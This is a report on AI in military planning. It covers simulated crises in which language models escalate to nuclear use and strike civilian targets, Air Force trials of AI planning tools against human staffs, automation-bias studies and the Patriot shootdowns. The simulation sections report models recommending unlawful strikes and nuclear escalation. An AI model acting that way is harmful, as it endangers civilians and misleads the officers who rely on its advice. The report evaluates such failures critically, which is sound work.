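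RAND's *Adversarial artificial intelligence* (2026), a study for the British foreign ministry, warns that governments and researchers have paid little attention to how attacks on AI could upset relations between rival states. For example, a government whose warning system fails during a crisis may not know whether the cause is a software fault or an enemy inside its network.

### Language models in simulated crises

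A language model can also fail without any interference. In an influential early study of how models behave in a crisis, Juan-Pablo Rivera and colleagues (2024) had them run invented countries that could negotiate trade agreements, launch cyberattacks or use nuclear weapons. All the models escalated at first, sometimes suddenly, according to a summary in *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026). Peaceful actions were more common than escalation, but most of the models chose violent or nuclear actions on rare occasions. Those models are now out of date, though later researchers have reused the study's design.

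*Red Lines and Grey Zones in the Fog of War* (Drinkall, 2025) adapted it to examine which targets models choose. Drinkall ran 90 simulations of an air conflict, 30 for each of three models. In each simulation, the same model played six anonymous countries over 14 turns and chose three actions per country per turn from a list of 30. Half the actions were strikes, divided equally among military targets, civilian targets such as hospitals, and dual-use targets such as bridges and power plants, which serve both soldiers and civilians. The law of war forbids attacks on civilian objects, but an attack on a dual-use target may be lawful, depending on the target's military value and the likely harm to civilians.

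Drinkall gave each civilian or dual-use target an expected number of casualties based on past attacks, ranging from 5 for a bridge to 221 for a residential city. The last column of the table shows the average per strike early and late in the simulations.

| Model | Civilian strikes per simulation (95% interval) | Simulations with a civilian strike | Dual-use strikes per simulation | Casualty score, turns 1–4 → turns 10–14 |
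|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA-3.1 | 3.47 (2.03 to 4.91) | About two-thirds | 17.4 | 24.9 → 37.4 |
| GPT-4o | 1.50 (0.41 to 2.59) | About one-third | 16.8 | 13.4 → 22.0 |
| Gemini-2.5 | 0.90 (0.11 to 1.69) | About one-sixth | 14.8 | 12.5 → 23.3 |

The intervals are wide, and for the number of civilian strikes only the difference between LLaMA and Gemini is statistically significant. All three models chose more harmful targets as the conflict went on, which a single-question test would not detect.

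Six countries taking three actions a turn for 14 turns make 252 choices, and choosing at random from the list would produce about 42 civilian strikes. Even LLaMA made fewer than four, so the models were mostly avoiding civilian targets. That is still a poor record, because the lawful number is zero. Drinkall acknowledges that offering the models so many strike options may have encouraged aggression, and he has no results from human players given the same list.

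In *AI Arms and Influence*, Payne (2026) set three models against one another in 21 simulated nuclear crises, which lasted 329 turns in total. On each turn, each player assessed the situation, predicted the other's next move, announced an intention and then secretly chose an action, which didn't have to match the announcement. The options ran from surrender to all-out nuclear war. Each model played 14 times, counting both sides when it faced a copy of itself. The table shows the share of those 14 in which the model reached or passed each level.

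| Model | Nuclear signalling | Tactical nuclear use | Threat of strategic attack | All-out nuclear war |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 100% | 86% | 64% | 0% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 100% | 79% | 29% | 7% |
| GPT-5.2 | 93% | 64% | 36% | 14% |

News reports differ on how often the models used tactical nuclear weapons, which are meant for the battlefield. Tom's Hardware's *AI chatbots used tactical nuclear weapons in 95% of AI war games* counts 20 of the 21 games, while Live Science's *AI war games almost always escalate to nuclear strikes, simulation shows* gives about 75%. Both figures can be right, because at least one side used the weapons in 20 games, but only 32 of the 42 players (76%) did.

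Both of GPT-5.2's all-out wars resulted from simulated accidents. Payne's simulation occasionally replaced a player's choice with a more violent one to represent such accidents. GPT-5.2 had chosen a final nuclear warning in one game and a wider nuclear campaign in the other. Gemini deliberately chose all-out war once.

Deadlines seemed to change GPT-5.2's behaviour. It used tactical weapons in one of its six appearances without a deadline and in all eight with one. Only some scenarios had deadlines, so Payne can't fully separate their effect from that of other scenario details. No model chose any of the eight concessions on offer, even when it was losing.

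Some of this aggression may come from the game itself, because a model that plays its assigned part well may look reckless. Payne told the models to play Cold War-style leaders, including one who liked taking risks. At least one scenario included a warning that an opportunity might not come again, and every game had a winner.

*The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues, 2026) took a simpler approach and collected far more data. It posed 151 scenarios to eight models as multiple-choice questions. Varying the country and the wording produced 9,514 prompts, and each model answered every prompt five times. The researchers were from the Center for Strategic and International Studies and Scale AI. Scale AI also helps to build Thunderforge, a planning tool for the Pentagon, so it has a commercial stake in how people judge such models.

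In the crisis scenarios, the models recommended threatening or using nuclear weapons in 8% to 23% of answers. Every model recommended nuclear use in less than 2% of answers. On average, the models recommended a nuclear threat or nuclear use in 31% of answers when advising North Korea and 10% when advising the United States. Jensen and colleagues don't call this bias, because countries have different nuclear doctrines and a good adviser might take them into account.

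The inconsistency between runs is harder to excuse, because only the order of the options changed. All five answers agreed on only 43% of the crisis prompts. On 24%, the same model recommended a nuclear option in some runs and a non-nuclear one in others. Gemini was the most consistent model, but it also chose nuclear use most often.

### From simulated leaders to staff tools

Sceptics can reasonably object that none of this predicts what happens when a staff uses a language model. The models in Drinkall's and Payne's simulations play national leaders, whereas a staff tool suggests options to an officer, who can consult a lawyer or reject the plan. Jensen and colleagues describe their format as "not an approximation of use". *Multi-Agent Strategic Games with LLMs* (2026) likewise does not claim that models directly mirror human decision-makers or states.

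GPT-5.2's willingness to use nuclear weapons depended heavily on the setting. It used them in nine of its 14 appearances in Payne's games, yet recommended their use in fewer than 2% of its answers to Jensen and colleagues. Repetition explains part of the gap. Payne's games averaged about 16 turns, and a 2% chance on each turn would add up to about 28% over a game. That is still well below the 64% he observed, so the rivalry, the roles or the deadlines probably made a difference too. In *Where Does AI Escalation Come From?*, League and Dawson (2026) ran their own game between two nuclear-armed states and concluded that nobody yet knows the source of the escalation.

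Other simulations have had milder results. *LLMs as Strategic Actors* (Solopova, Skorik and colleagues, 2026) compared the choices of six models with those of humans in four crisis scenarios. They were close in the first rounds and diverged later. The models' explanations stressed stability and cooperation and contained little reasoning about an adversary. A staff might find such a model's advice too trusting of the enemy.

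The best reply to the sceptics is that a stress test can be useful without predicting everyday use. Matlin (2026), in *Position*, argues that open-ended wargames are suited to exposing failures in models that influence decisions, but that passing one doesn't prove a model safe. Drinkall's results are therefore useful even if his scenario is artificial. They show that the models' training doesn't reliably stop them from choosing a hospital as a target, so anyone who builds a targeting tool on such a model needs to add a safeguard and test it. But his rates shouldn't be used to estimate how many unlawful strikes a model would suggest to a real headquarters.

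The inconsistency that Jensen and colleagues found is more likely to carry over, because it doesn't depend on the model playing a president. Two officers could ask the same tool the same question and get different advice. The researchers also point out that a finished product, with its own instructions, documents and software, may behave differently from the underlying model, and want developers to test the product separately.

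Such a test would run the actual staff tool through the same scenario many times and count the unlawful recommendations. If 300 independent runs produced none, the testers could be 95% confident that the rate for that scenario was below about 1%. At a rate of 1%, a headquarters that asks for 100 plans a day might still get about one unlawful recommendation daily, which someone would have to notice.

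## Experiments that pit AI planning tools against human staffs

A flawed machine-generated plan may still be useful if the staff's own plan would have been worse or too late. To find out, researchers have to give people and software the same problems. The US Air Force did this three times in 2025 in its Decision Advantage Sprint for Human-Machine Teaming (DASH) series, and held two more events in May and July 2026.

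### How the sprints work

Most of the people in these experiments are air battle managers, who watch the airspace on screens and tell aircraft where to go and what to attack. In sprints of about two weeks, programmers from several unnamed companies and one Air Force team work beside them in Las Vegas, writing software and testing it in simulated combat. Each sprint in 2025 focused on one part of an Air Force model that breaks command and control into 52 decisions, according to DefenseScoop's *AI tools accelerated battle management decisions during latest Air Force DASH wargame*.

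In DASH 1, in April 2025, US and Canadian battle managers had to work out which actions were possible, permitted and desirable towards something on the screen, such as attacking, rescuing or resupplying it. They worked through a scenario without help, then faced similar but not identical scenarios with the new tools (Henley, 2025, *Air Force DASH sprint pioneers human-machine teaming for faster battle management decisions*). With the software, their average decision time fell to a seventh. The software also produced three times as many valid solutions, with errors "on par" with human ones.

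The crews always used the tools second, so they had already had some practice by then. Practice is unlikely to explain all of a sevenfold gain, but the Air Force could have ruled it out by having half the crews start with the tools. Most of the public record comes from interviews with the officers in charge or from Henley, who writes press releases for the wing that hosts the sprints.

### DASH 2: eight seconds against sixteen minutes

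In July 2025, six companies and the Air Force team built tools to match weapons to targets. A battle manager might need a missile on one aircraft, a second weapon on another, an intelligence aircraft in support and a data link between them. Some of the weapons might belong to the Army or Navy. The software took each new task and returned a ranked list of options, often with reasons.

Major General Robert Claude, the Space Force representative on the team that leads the series, gave the best-known result in The War Zone's *Air Force AI Targeting Tests Show Promise, Despite Hallucinations*. The software produced ten options in roughly eight seconds, while the human crew took 16 minutes to produce three. Henley, in *Air Force experiments with AI, boosts battle management speed and accuracy*, reports that two companies' tools each produced more than 6,000 solutions to roughly 20 problems in an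 hour, or about 300 per problem.

These figures are hard to reconcile. Taking eight seconds instead of 16 minutes is 120 times faster, but Colonel John Ohlund, who directs the team, told DefenseScoop that the machines were 16 times faster. Ten options is about three times as many as three, but Ohlund said thirty times. One of the battle managers said the process took about ten minutes without the software. Ohlund may have included the time people took to read the options, or averaged over several tools, but the published accounts don't include an explanation. The software was clearly much faster, but no particular multiple is reliable.

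Henley reports that the software was about as accurate as humans. General Claude was more critical, saying that the machine's options "weren't necessarily completely viable". In his example, software proposed a weapon that uses an infrared sensor to home in on heat, without accounting for the cloudy sky. He thought two weeks had been too short to build in the necessary checks.

Both descriptions can be correct, because "on par" only means that people and the software made mistakes at about the same rate. If 30% of options are bad, a crew that writes three has about one bad option to catch, while software that writes 300 produces 90.

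### The burden of checking

The Air Force reported that about 70% of the recommendations from one company's tool were valid. At that rate, a tool that produces 6,000 options an hour would produce 1,800 bad ones. An officer who spent 30 seconds on each option would need 50 hours to check them all. Raising validity to 90% would cut the bad options to 600, but the review would take just as long because the officer would still have to check every option.

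The software ranks its options by how well they meet the commander's intent, so defenders of the tools can reply that an officer would read only the top few. The table shows how much time this saves over 20 problems.

| Options read | Time per option | Total time |
|---|---|---|
| All 6,000 | 30 seconds | 50 hours |
| Top three for each problem | 30 seconds | 30 minutes |
| Top three for each problem | 2 minutes | 2 hours |
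| Top one for each problem | 2 minutes | 40 minutes |

Ranking therefore makes the burden manageable, but reading the options takes longer than generating them. For a single problem, eight seconds of computing and 30 seconds of reading for each of three options add up to 98 seconds, about ten times faster than the crew's 16 minutes. If each option takes two minutes to read, the process is less than three times faster. Two minutes is not long to review a package of several aircraft that need fuel, escorts and a working data link.

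The reply also depends on the ranking being sound. If errors were independent, three options that are each 70% likely to be valid would all be bad less than 3% of the time. But the Air Force says that a single fix to the algorithm would have raised that company's validity from about 70% to more than 90%. One fault therefore caused at least two-thirds of the bad options, and errors with a common cause tend to appear together. On a cloudy day, software that ignores cloud could put infrared missiles in all three top places. It may even rank them higher than other missiles, because a pilot can often fire one and turn away at once. An officer prone to automation bias would then be choosing among three options with the same flaw.

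A shared fault is at least easy to correct once somebody has found it. A rule that rejects infrared weapons under thick cloud could screen 6,000 options almost instantly, if the software receives up-to-date weather data.

Long lists of options are most useful when they contain something the crew would have missed. Staff Sergeant Jacob Mucheberger told DefenseScoop that when he needs to investigate something, he automatically thinks of a reconnaissance aircraft, although a satellite might do the job without endangering a crew. He added that he lacked the training to make full use of other services' equipment. This makes human review difficult, because a battle manager is least able to check the options that add most to his own ideas.

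### DASH 3: 97% against 48%

The third sprint, in September 2025, required complete courses of action. If a bomber could approach a target from several directions, for example, each route would carry different risks and need its own refuelling, jamming and reconnaissance. US, Canadian and British operators took part, again with six companies and one Air Force team.

*Human-machine teaming in battle management* (Henley, 2026) reports that people typically took around 19 minutes and that evaluators judged 48% of their options "viable and tactically valid". The software took less than a minute, and the best tool scored 97%. Ohlund said his team had observed no hallucinations, meaning false or irrelevant output that a model presents as sound.

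The 97% is the best tool's score, and the Air Force has not published the other tools' scores or an average. The top score in a group tends to overstate that tool's accuracy, because luck helps decide which tool comes first. If six tools were each right 85% of the time and evaluators scored 30 plans from each, the highest of the six scores would average about 93%. A buyer wants the best tool, but should test it again on new problems before trusting its score.

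The Air Force has also not published how many plans it scored, but chance alone is unlikely to explain such a wide gap. Even if the human figure came from only 25 plans, of which 12 were valid, the 95% confidence interval would run from about 30% to 67%, far below 97%.

The scoring is a bigger uncertainty. The public accounts omit the criteria for a valid plan and whether the evaluators knew which plans came from machines. In these sprints, operators and developers work side by side to improve the software, so an evaluator who had helped with a tool might well favor it. The Air Force could reduce this risk by putting all the plans into one format, removing the names, and having officers who took no part in the sprints score them.

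Ohlund himself listed several reasons for caution in Breaking Defense's *Air Force says AI tools outperform human planners in 'battle management' experiment*. The organisers deliberately gave the operators unfamiliar problems, such as protecting a disabled Navy ship, and put them under time pressure. Most of the operators had trained for air operations, and one had two years' training and no experience of electronic warfare. They worked with unclassified substitutes for the data they normally use. Before the experiment, the operators and the developers received the same documents, about 20 pages that included tables of missiles and jammers. Under pressure, the operators forgot or misremembered some of this material, which software can't do.

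Tired junior staff would also face unfamiliar problems in a real war, so the 48% may be a reasonable estimate for them. A commander deciding whether to replace part of an existing process would also need a separate estimate for experienced planners doing their usual work.

The winning tool also depended on a good deal of human preparation, which is not included in the time of less than a minute. Its developers had put all the data into a consistent format, adjusted the spreadsheets and translated the written guidance into a form the software could use. This work is worthwhile if a staff then solves hundreds of problems with the same data, but much less so if the data change every morning.

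DASH 3 did only limited testing of weather, which caused the error General Claude described after DASH 2. The simulation couldn't fully include weather, so the organisers used what they call white cards, manually telling participants that an airfield had closed or an aircraft was late. Ohlund said weather "wasn't a primary focus". Lieutenant Colonel Shawn Finney, whose squadron hosted the sprint, calls it a key focus in SIGNAL Media's *Navigating ‘Human-in-the-Loop’ and ‘Human-on-the-Loop’*, though he seems to have meant how the crew handled such events. Either way, the 97% is weak evidence that the tools had learned to keep infrared weapons out of cloud.

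Ohlund said none of the tools was ready for operational use. First Lieutenant Ashley Nguyen, who took part, described some of their output as "about 80% solutions" that gave the crew a foundation to build on. This suggests it would probably be more useful to compare a crew working alone with the same crew correcting a machine's draft than to compare people with software, as the headline figures for DASH 3 do.

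### The 2026 rounds

In the Air Force's model, producing a course of action is only one of 13 steps towards an executable plan. In May 2026 the service connected the tasks from all three 2025 sprints in a larger experiment called MASH. One company's tool identified possible actions, another's matched weapons to them, and a third's added the supporting aircraft and timing. The Air Force Research Laboratory wrote software to pass data between the tools.

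Errors can accumulate in such a chain. If each of three tools is right 97% of the time and their errors are independent, the final result is right about 91% of the time. If each tool is right 90% of the time, that falls to 73%. With 13 steps at 97% each, it would be 67%. People can catch mistakes between steps, but each check uses some of the time the software saved.

The most concrete result from MASH is an account by one captain, Adam Sochia, whom Henley quotes in *Space Force integrates with Air Force in AI sprint*. Sochia said that a task had taken his team 50 minutes to an hour a week earlier, and that with the tool they could finish five or six in that time. His team had also had a week of practice. Ohlund told DefenseScoop, in *Air Force, Space Force combine multiple AI tools*, that the data analysis was continuing and that early trends showed a large gain in speed, but he gave no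 figure for validity.

As described, the July 2026 sprint had a stronger design. Henley's *DAF accelerates joint C2 with AI, Space Force integration* describes baseline runs and runs with the companies' software, rules of engagement that changed mid-scenario, and live measurements that crews and developers could see after each trial. The release contains none of those measurements, so the Air Force has published less about results as its experiments have become more realistic.

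### Army staffs and other planners

The US Army's Command and General Staff College compared AI-assisted groups with more conventional staffs in November 2025. Two groups of 16 officer-students spent three days developing courses of action, then wargamed them with AI, testing each plan turn by turn against an enemy's likely responses. Small Wars Journal (2026) reports that the groups completed nine full turns between them in under three hours, plus a short side scenario on chemical, biological or nuclear contamination of a supply hub. Teams working by hand in the same period finished two turns at most, and many finished one.

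The two AI groups completed nine turns between them, or four or five each, so they were roughly two to five times faster than the manual teams. That is far smaller than the Air Force's multiples, and perhaps more believable, since people still have to discuss every move. The article also counts the nine turns as equivalent to 900, because the software ran hundreds of random variations within each turn. Such variations can show how much a result depends on luck, but they don't add new ideas about what the enemy might do, which are much of what a staff hopes to get from another turn.

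Faster planning is useful here only if the extra iterations improve the plan. The U.S. Army's *US Army Command and General Staff College leads AI integration* reports that the software found blind spots in the students' courses of action. To measure that benefit, reviewers would have to count the blind spots left in both sets of plans without knowing which groups had used AI.

Experiments outside the United States include the first AI-enabled wargame at NATO's Joint Warfare Centre in Norway, held on 28 November 2025. According to the Centre's *From Strategy to Code* (2025), it used AI in every aspect of the game at once to see whether people and software could work together. This gives a broad view of the problems but makes it hard to tell which uses of AI helped and which got in the way. In Britain, *Evaluating an LLM-based Course-of-Action-Analysis assistant for simulated tactical decision-making*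 (Price, Coutino and Moore, 2025) studied a narrower tool, a language model that helps to analyse tactical options.

Squad leaders have even less evidence to rely on, although Corbett plans an in-person study of how much AGAMOTTO would reduce or increase the time and mental effort they spend.

All these comparisons depend on experts being able to recognise a good plan. *MA-Bench* (Lafuente-Mercado, Sincero and colleagues, 2026) tested how far experts agree. It covers mission analysis, in which a staff works out its tasks, limits, assumptions and risks before proposing a course of action. Planning experts wrote ten fictional crises, each with ten to twelve documents, and 1,257 pass-or-fail requirements for the resulting briefs. When four qualified planners graded the same 190 items, their agreement was only 0.42 on a scale where 0 is the level expected by chance and 1 is complete agreement.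 If specialists differ that much over narrow written requirements, a broad verdict such as "viable and tactically valid" could depend heavily on who gives it.

Twenty language models then wrote briefs, which another model graded. The best, Meta's Muse Spark 1.3, got 62% of the items right. The models met 58% of the requirements whose answer was in a single document, but only 33% of those that called for a planner's inference. They were particularly bad at identifying what the commander would need to know before later decisions. A content filter cut off every brief that Claude Fable 5.1 wrote for one crisis and four out of five for another.

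About 60% of the missed requirements were plain omissions, and fewer than 2% involved incorrect or unsupported statements. An officer who checks a brief line by line will catch few of these omissions, because the text that is there may contain no errors. Evaluators using a validity score like the one in DASH could also miss them if they judged only the options presented and didn't ask which better ones were absent.

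The benchmark has no briefs written by human staffs, so a tired division staff might score higher or lower than 62%. Lafuente-Mercado and colleagues, most of whom work for Scale AI, have released the documents and requirements. A staff college could therefore make the comparison by giving the same packets to its students, some with a language model and some without, and having outside planners grade the briefs blind.

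## How far people rely on automated advice

If a language model suggests one unlawful strike in every 100 plans, it does little harm as long as the officer reading the plans notices the error. People can fail at this check by accepting a wrong recommendation (automation bias) or rejecting a right one (algorithm aversion).

### Trusting too much and too little

Automation bias can make people act wrongly or fail to act. An officer might order an attack on a farm lorry because a detector labelled it a launcher. An analyst might stop searching a wood because the detector found nothing there.

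Algorithm aversion can be just as harmful. Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin (2026), in *What is Human in Judgment?*, cite the USS Vincennes, a US cruiser that shot down an Iranian airliner in 1988. By their account, the ship's combat system correctly identified the aircraft as civilian, and the crew overruled it under extreme stress. Kreps (2025), in *AI on the Frontline*, says the operators misread ambiguous signals, so this may not be a pure case of aversion.

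Checking a recommendation takes time and attention. People short of either may accept the machine's answer or stick to their first impression without checking, so time pressure can make both errors more common. Fatigue probably has the same effect. Journalists have reported that approvals in Gaza took only seconds, which would leave almost no time to check.

Checking a machine that is usually right seems pointless. If it errs once in 200 recommendations and each check takes two minutes, an officer who checks them all spends nearly seven hours per error. Kahn and colleagues cite a 2016 review by David Lyell and Enrico Coiera, which found that people made more automation-bias errors with a consistently accurate aid than with one whose accuracy varied. However, Horowitz and Kahn (2023) note in *Bending the Automation Bias Curve* that people become more distrustful after seeing a system fail,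 even if it is normally very reliable.

### An aircraft test in nine countries

Horowitz and Kahn gave an aircraft-identification task to about 9,000 adults, 1,000 each in Britain, France, Sweden, Russia, China, Japan, South Korea, Australia and the United States. The samples represented each country's adult population, except in Russia and China, where they covered only city dwellers.

Participants learned to tell their own country's aircraft from an adversary's by the shape of the wings and tail. After five untimed practice rounds with feedback, they classified ten more aircraft, each partly hidden, with 10 or 7 seconds for each. In most rounds, an AI algorithm or a human analyst then gave an opinion, and participants could change their answer. The researchers described this adviser as either extensively tested or still in testing, and decided at random whether its advice would be right.

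Participants changed their answers in 23% of the rounds with advice. When the advice came from an AI, the rate varied with their AI background, an index of knowledge, familiarity and experience. It was 20% for people with the least background, highest, at 25%, for those with somewhat more, and 16% for those with the most. Horowitz and Kahn interpret this as a version of the Dunning-Kruger effect, in which people who know a little about a subject overestimate their understanding.

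The 16% estimate for experts is the least certain because it depends on a curve fitted mostly to data from people who knew little about AI. Three-quarters of participants scored below about 0.31 on a scale from 0 to 1, and only 25 people answered both knowledge questions correctly.

Changing an answer could be sensible, since about half the advice was right. Participants had also got only 53% of the practice rounds right, barely better than chance, and someone who is guessing loses little by taking advice. Those who got every practice round right later changed 18% of their answers after AI advice, compared with more than 25% among those who got none right. It is reasonable for less skilled people to rely more on advice if the AI is good, but it means the people least able to spot an error are the most likely to accept one. Harder rounds raised the rate of switching after AI advice by about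 3.5 percentage points.

### Cadets and serving officers

In May 2025 Kahn and colleagues gave the same test to 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's officer academy. They compared the cadets with 702 people from the earlier survey who were 25 or younger and had attended university. The table covers the easier rounds, in which participants could check the aircraft against a guide. The researchers adjusted the figures in the second row for age, sex, practice scores, AI background and attitudes to AI.

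| | Cadets | Young civilians |
|---|---|---|
| Correct answers in practice | 77% | 52% |
| Switched to the AI's answer when it was wrong (95% interval) | 8.3% (4.4 to 12.1) | 18.2% (15.0 to 21.3) |

The real difference between cadets and civilians may be larger. Because there were only two possible answers, wrong advice could mislead only participants who had started with the right one. If participants were as accurate in these rounds as in practice, the AI's advice led roughly 11% of the initially correct cadets and 35% of the initially correct civilians to switch to the wrong answer.

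Kahn and colleagues think West Point's training in AI and decision-making may explain the gap, but don't claim to have proved it. The civilians took the test three years earlier and came from nine countries, while the cadets received a little course credit. The cadets were also much better at the task, and the statistical adjustment for skill may not have removed that advantage because five practice rounds measure skill only roughly.

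The paper also reports that cadets and civilians rejected correct AI advice at nearly the same rate, in 44% and 45% of all trials with AI advice. These figures are doubtful because only about half the advice was correct, so they would mean that participants rejected roughly nine in ten correct recommendations. The paper counts advice as followed only when a participant switched answers. It describes counting only cases in which the AI contradicted the participant, but the totals suggest that it also counted participants who were already right as rejecting the advice. The comparison therefore provides little evidence about under-trust.

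There is less evidence on serving officers. Paul Lushenko published an experiment with US military personnel in 2025, after he and Robert Sparrow had studied cadets' attitudes. Kahn and colleagues say this work shows that military respondents trust AI in theory but are conservative about how forces should use and oversee it. An officer who expresses caution in a survey may still approve whatever the software recommends when tired.

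The aircraft tests measured behaviour, but only on a task for junior personnel. They can't show whether a colonel comparing three plans over a day relies on AI more than a lieutenant with seven seconds, or whether either would treat a supply route differently from a strike. The colonel has more time and a staff to help, but is further from the original images and reports. Kahn and colleagues want to repeat the test with non-commissioned officers, other services and officers later in their careers. Kreps reports that NATO members already apply different confidence thresholds and operating rules to their AI systems.

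Experience doesn't reliably protect people from automation bias. *What is Wrong With Automation Bias?* describes one study in which less experienced radiologists were more likely to follow an AI system's recommendation, and another in which experienced pilots were more prone to errors of omission than inexperienced ones.

Nobody in the aircraft tests was in danger, responsible for other soldiers or at the end of a 12-hour shift. Participants faced no consequences for a wrong answer, whereas a crew that wrongly holds fire may die. They received no feedback after practice, and the advice was right only about half the time, so they couldn't develop the trust that comes from months of using a machine that is nearly always right. The design also couldn't measure errors of omission, because participants who received no advice had no chance to revise their answers. The experiments are therefore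 better evidence of what changes people's reliance on advice than of how often a crew under fire will make a mistake.

### The Patriot shootdowns of 2003

During the invasion of Iraq in 2003, US Patriot batteries shot down two friendly aircraft. The first was a British Tornado, one of a pair returning to Ali Al Salem air base in Kuwait in the early hours of 23 March. The British Ministry of Defence published the official inquiry's findings in *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR Mk4A ZG710* (2004).

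As the Tornado began its descent, Patriot's software compared its flight with stored criteria and classified it as an anti-radiation missile, a weapon that homes in on radar. The criteria were very broad because they covered missiles from all over the world, not just those Iraq was known to have. MIT Technology Review explains that Patriot shows the crew its computers' conclusions as icons on a screen. The crew had been watching for Iraqi ballistic missiles, and now saw the symbol for an anti-radiation missile coming straight at them.

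The battery sent an encrypted "identification friend or foe" signal, which friendly aircraft are supposed to answer automatically. The Tornado didn't answer because its equipment had a fault, probably a power failure that didn't show in the cockpit. All coalition aircraft also used a simpler, unencrypted code, but the battery didn't have it loaded. The battery's communications equipment was still on the way from the United States, and it could reach battalion headquarters only through a radio relay with a neighbouring battery. The crew fired, and the missile killed both airmen.

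The Ministry of Defence says the crew had about one minute to decide. *Looking Back at 20 Years of MANPRINT on Patriot* (Hawley, 2007), a review for the US Army Research Laboratory, says it had less than ten seconds. The Cove, an Australian Army website, gives three minutes from classification to destruction. These figures may cover different parts of the engagement. The British inquiry concluded that if the crew had waited, the software would probably have reclassified the Tornado as its flight path changed.

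The crew had followed their rules of engagement, as US Central Command also concluded, according to *Probe Says Tornado Jet Downed in 'Perceived Self-Defense'* (2004). How much automation bias was to blame is therefore debatable. The crew trusted the display, but they had almost nothing to compare it with. The inquiry judged that a wider picture of the airspace would probably have helped them recognise a friendly aircraft.

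Hawley uses the term automation bias, but traces the problem to decisions made years earlier. Operational tests had shown that the software sometimes misclassified aircraft. Developers didn't fully correct this, and crew training didn't include the warning. Patriot's culture encouraged crews to react quickly and trust the system "without question". Government Executive's *Army describes Patriot missile friendly fire problems* (2003) quotes an Army briefing that said crews had trained mainly against ballistic missiles for 12 years and had lost some of the skills needed to keep track of everything else in the air.

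In the second shootdown, in early April, the software classified a US Navy F/A-18 as a ballistic missile. The pilot, Nathan White, died. *Investigation Finds U.S. Missiles Downed Navy Jet* (Ricks, 2004) reports that the military investigation attributed the shootdown to mistakes involving operators at two Patriot batteries.

The Defense Science Board (2005), which advises the Pentagon, counted about 41,000 coalition sorties in 30 days and nine enemy missiles that Patriot engaged. US batteries shot down two friendly aircraft, or about one per 20,000 sorties, so most crews would never have seen the system make such an error. But the batteries fired in only 11 engagements, and those two shootdowns made up 18% of them. Crews could therefore have long experience of a reliable system and still face a substantial risk of error on the rare occasions when its advice was to fire.

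The Board judged Patriot's defence against the missiles a substantial success and said that a heavy missile attack would require largely automatic operation, but it still wanted operators to have more control. Letting software handle missiles while people decided about aircraft would not have protected either aircraft, because the software had classified both as missiles.

After the Tornado inquiry, the head of the RAF's Strike Command called for every aircraft to check its identification equipment with a controller after take-off, and for a cockpit warning that covered every type of failure in that equipment. The Ministry of Defence said in 2004 that work on these changes was under way. The US Army revised Patriot's software and tried moving the decision to fire from two people in a van to a larger team at battalion headquarters, which had a better view of the airspace.

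Hawley's team observed an operational test of the changes, for which soldiers had trained until the summer of 2006. Simulated shootdowns of friendly aircraft were still "all-too-frequent", and many of the human errors from 2003 recurred. The crews had completed their training events without reaching the required standard, so the test couldn't establish whether the new software and larger team would work with competent crews. The Army later began to revise its training to emphasize active thinking over drills.

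### Remedies and their evidence

Telling people how well tested a tool is can change how much they rely on it. Kahn and colleagues found that cadets changed their answers nearly twice as often when the adviser was described as well tested, while the young civilians hardly responded to the description. The researchers consider the cadets well calibrated, but they had set the accuracy of the advice at random, regardless of the description, so the cadets gained nothing by trusting the "extensively tested" adviser more. Such a label is useful only if it is true for the conditions in which a unit is working.

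The same problem affects confidence scores. Kreps proposes common thresholds under which allied forces might be allowed to act immediately on a high score, but would need human review for a medium score and more intelligence for a low one. This could make the forces more consistent, but she does not test it. Where launchers are rare, an object with a 90% score may have only an 8% chance of being a launcher. If the thresholds use scores that are not corrected for this rarity, forces could act on the detector's highest-scoring false alarms without human review.

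Explaining automated advice has had mixed results. Kahn and colleagues cite a 2025 review by Romeo and Conti, which found that the most effective designs make users examine the advice and verify it independently. Explanations that are simplistic or hard to follow can increase misplaced trust, especially among people who know little about AI. For example, a box that reads "launcher: long body, raised tubes" may persuade an analyst that a lorry carrying pipes is a launcher.

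Some experimental evidence suggests that making people pause or think first reduces over-reliance on AI advice. In a 2021 experiment on choosing healthier meals, Zana Buçinca and colleagues used methods such as having participants commit to an answer before seeing the AI's, or wait for its advice. These methods reduced over-reliance more than explanations did, though participants disliked the most effective ones. Both aircraft tests also asked for an answer first, so reliance could be higher on a system like Patriot, where the crew sees the machine's conclusion first. A delay might have saved the Tornado, but it could be fatal when the target really is a missile.

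A second person helps only if they have different information, because two officers looking at the same misleading icon will probably make the same mistake. The F/A-18 case shows that involving more than one battery does not guarantee that a mistake will be caught. Better communications with units that have other sensors would address this weakness more directly than adding another person to the van.

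Training on known failures is a plausible remedy, but little direct evidence from military units supports it. The West Point results are encouraging but don't isolate the effect of training. Hawley quotes a Defense Science Board recommendation for simulations with confusing scenarios and "unbriefed surprises". Such simulations would at least prevent crews from learning that the display is always right.

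Units could also measure their own checking directly by inserting known errors into routine work, as airport security services do when they add images of fake weapons to X-rays of real bags. If officers caught 14 of 20 planted errors, their detection rate would be about 70%, though with so few errors the 95% interval would run from roughly 46% to 88%. The unit would have to ensure that a supervisor removed each planted error before anyone could act on it.

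## Field exercises and unit pilots

Since September 2025, the US Army's 4th Infantry Division in Colorado and 25th Infantry Division in Hawaii have been taking new command software into the field, where it has to work with howitzers and field radios, and in bad weather. The software is part of Next Generation Command and Control (NGC2), which the Army intends to replace the separate systems it now uses to manage artillery, supplies and airspace. Participants in the aircraft tests and planning sprints worked indoors, on computers with steady power and a network.

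### One data layer, many applications

NGC2 keeps data in one shared layer, and each warfighting function gets applications that read from it. With separate systems, a staff officer who wants to know whether the battery nearest a target has enough shells may have to ask the supply section and type its answer into the artillery software. *Accelerating transformative technologies aids commanders’ readiness across the Pacific* (Bailey, 2026) describes four layers: applications, data and AI, infrastructure (mainly servers), and transport (radios, satellite links and a private 5G mobile network that the unit runs itself). Data on enemy jamming, for example, used to stay mostly with a specialist cell. Pilots can now use it to see where they may lose satellite navigation, and gunners can use it to see where guided shells may go astray.

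Local servers are supposed to keep a unit working when its links fail. A battalion with its own copy of the data can still see its own trucks and ammunition, plus the last reported positions of its neighbours. Those positions are soon out of date, since a convoy driving at 40 km/h may be 20 km away after half an hour. According to a company account in COTS Journal, NGC2 ran only on forward computers in the 4th Infantry Division's first exercise and on both forward computers and the cloud in its second. The artillery application can therefore work without a distant data centre, at least for a small number of guns.

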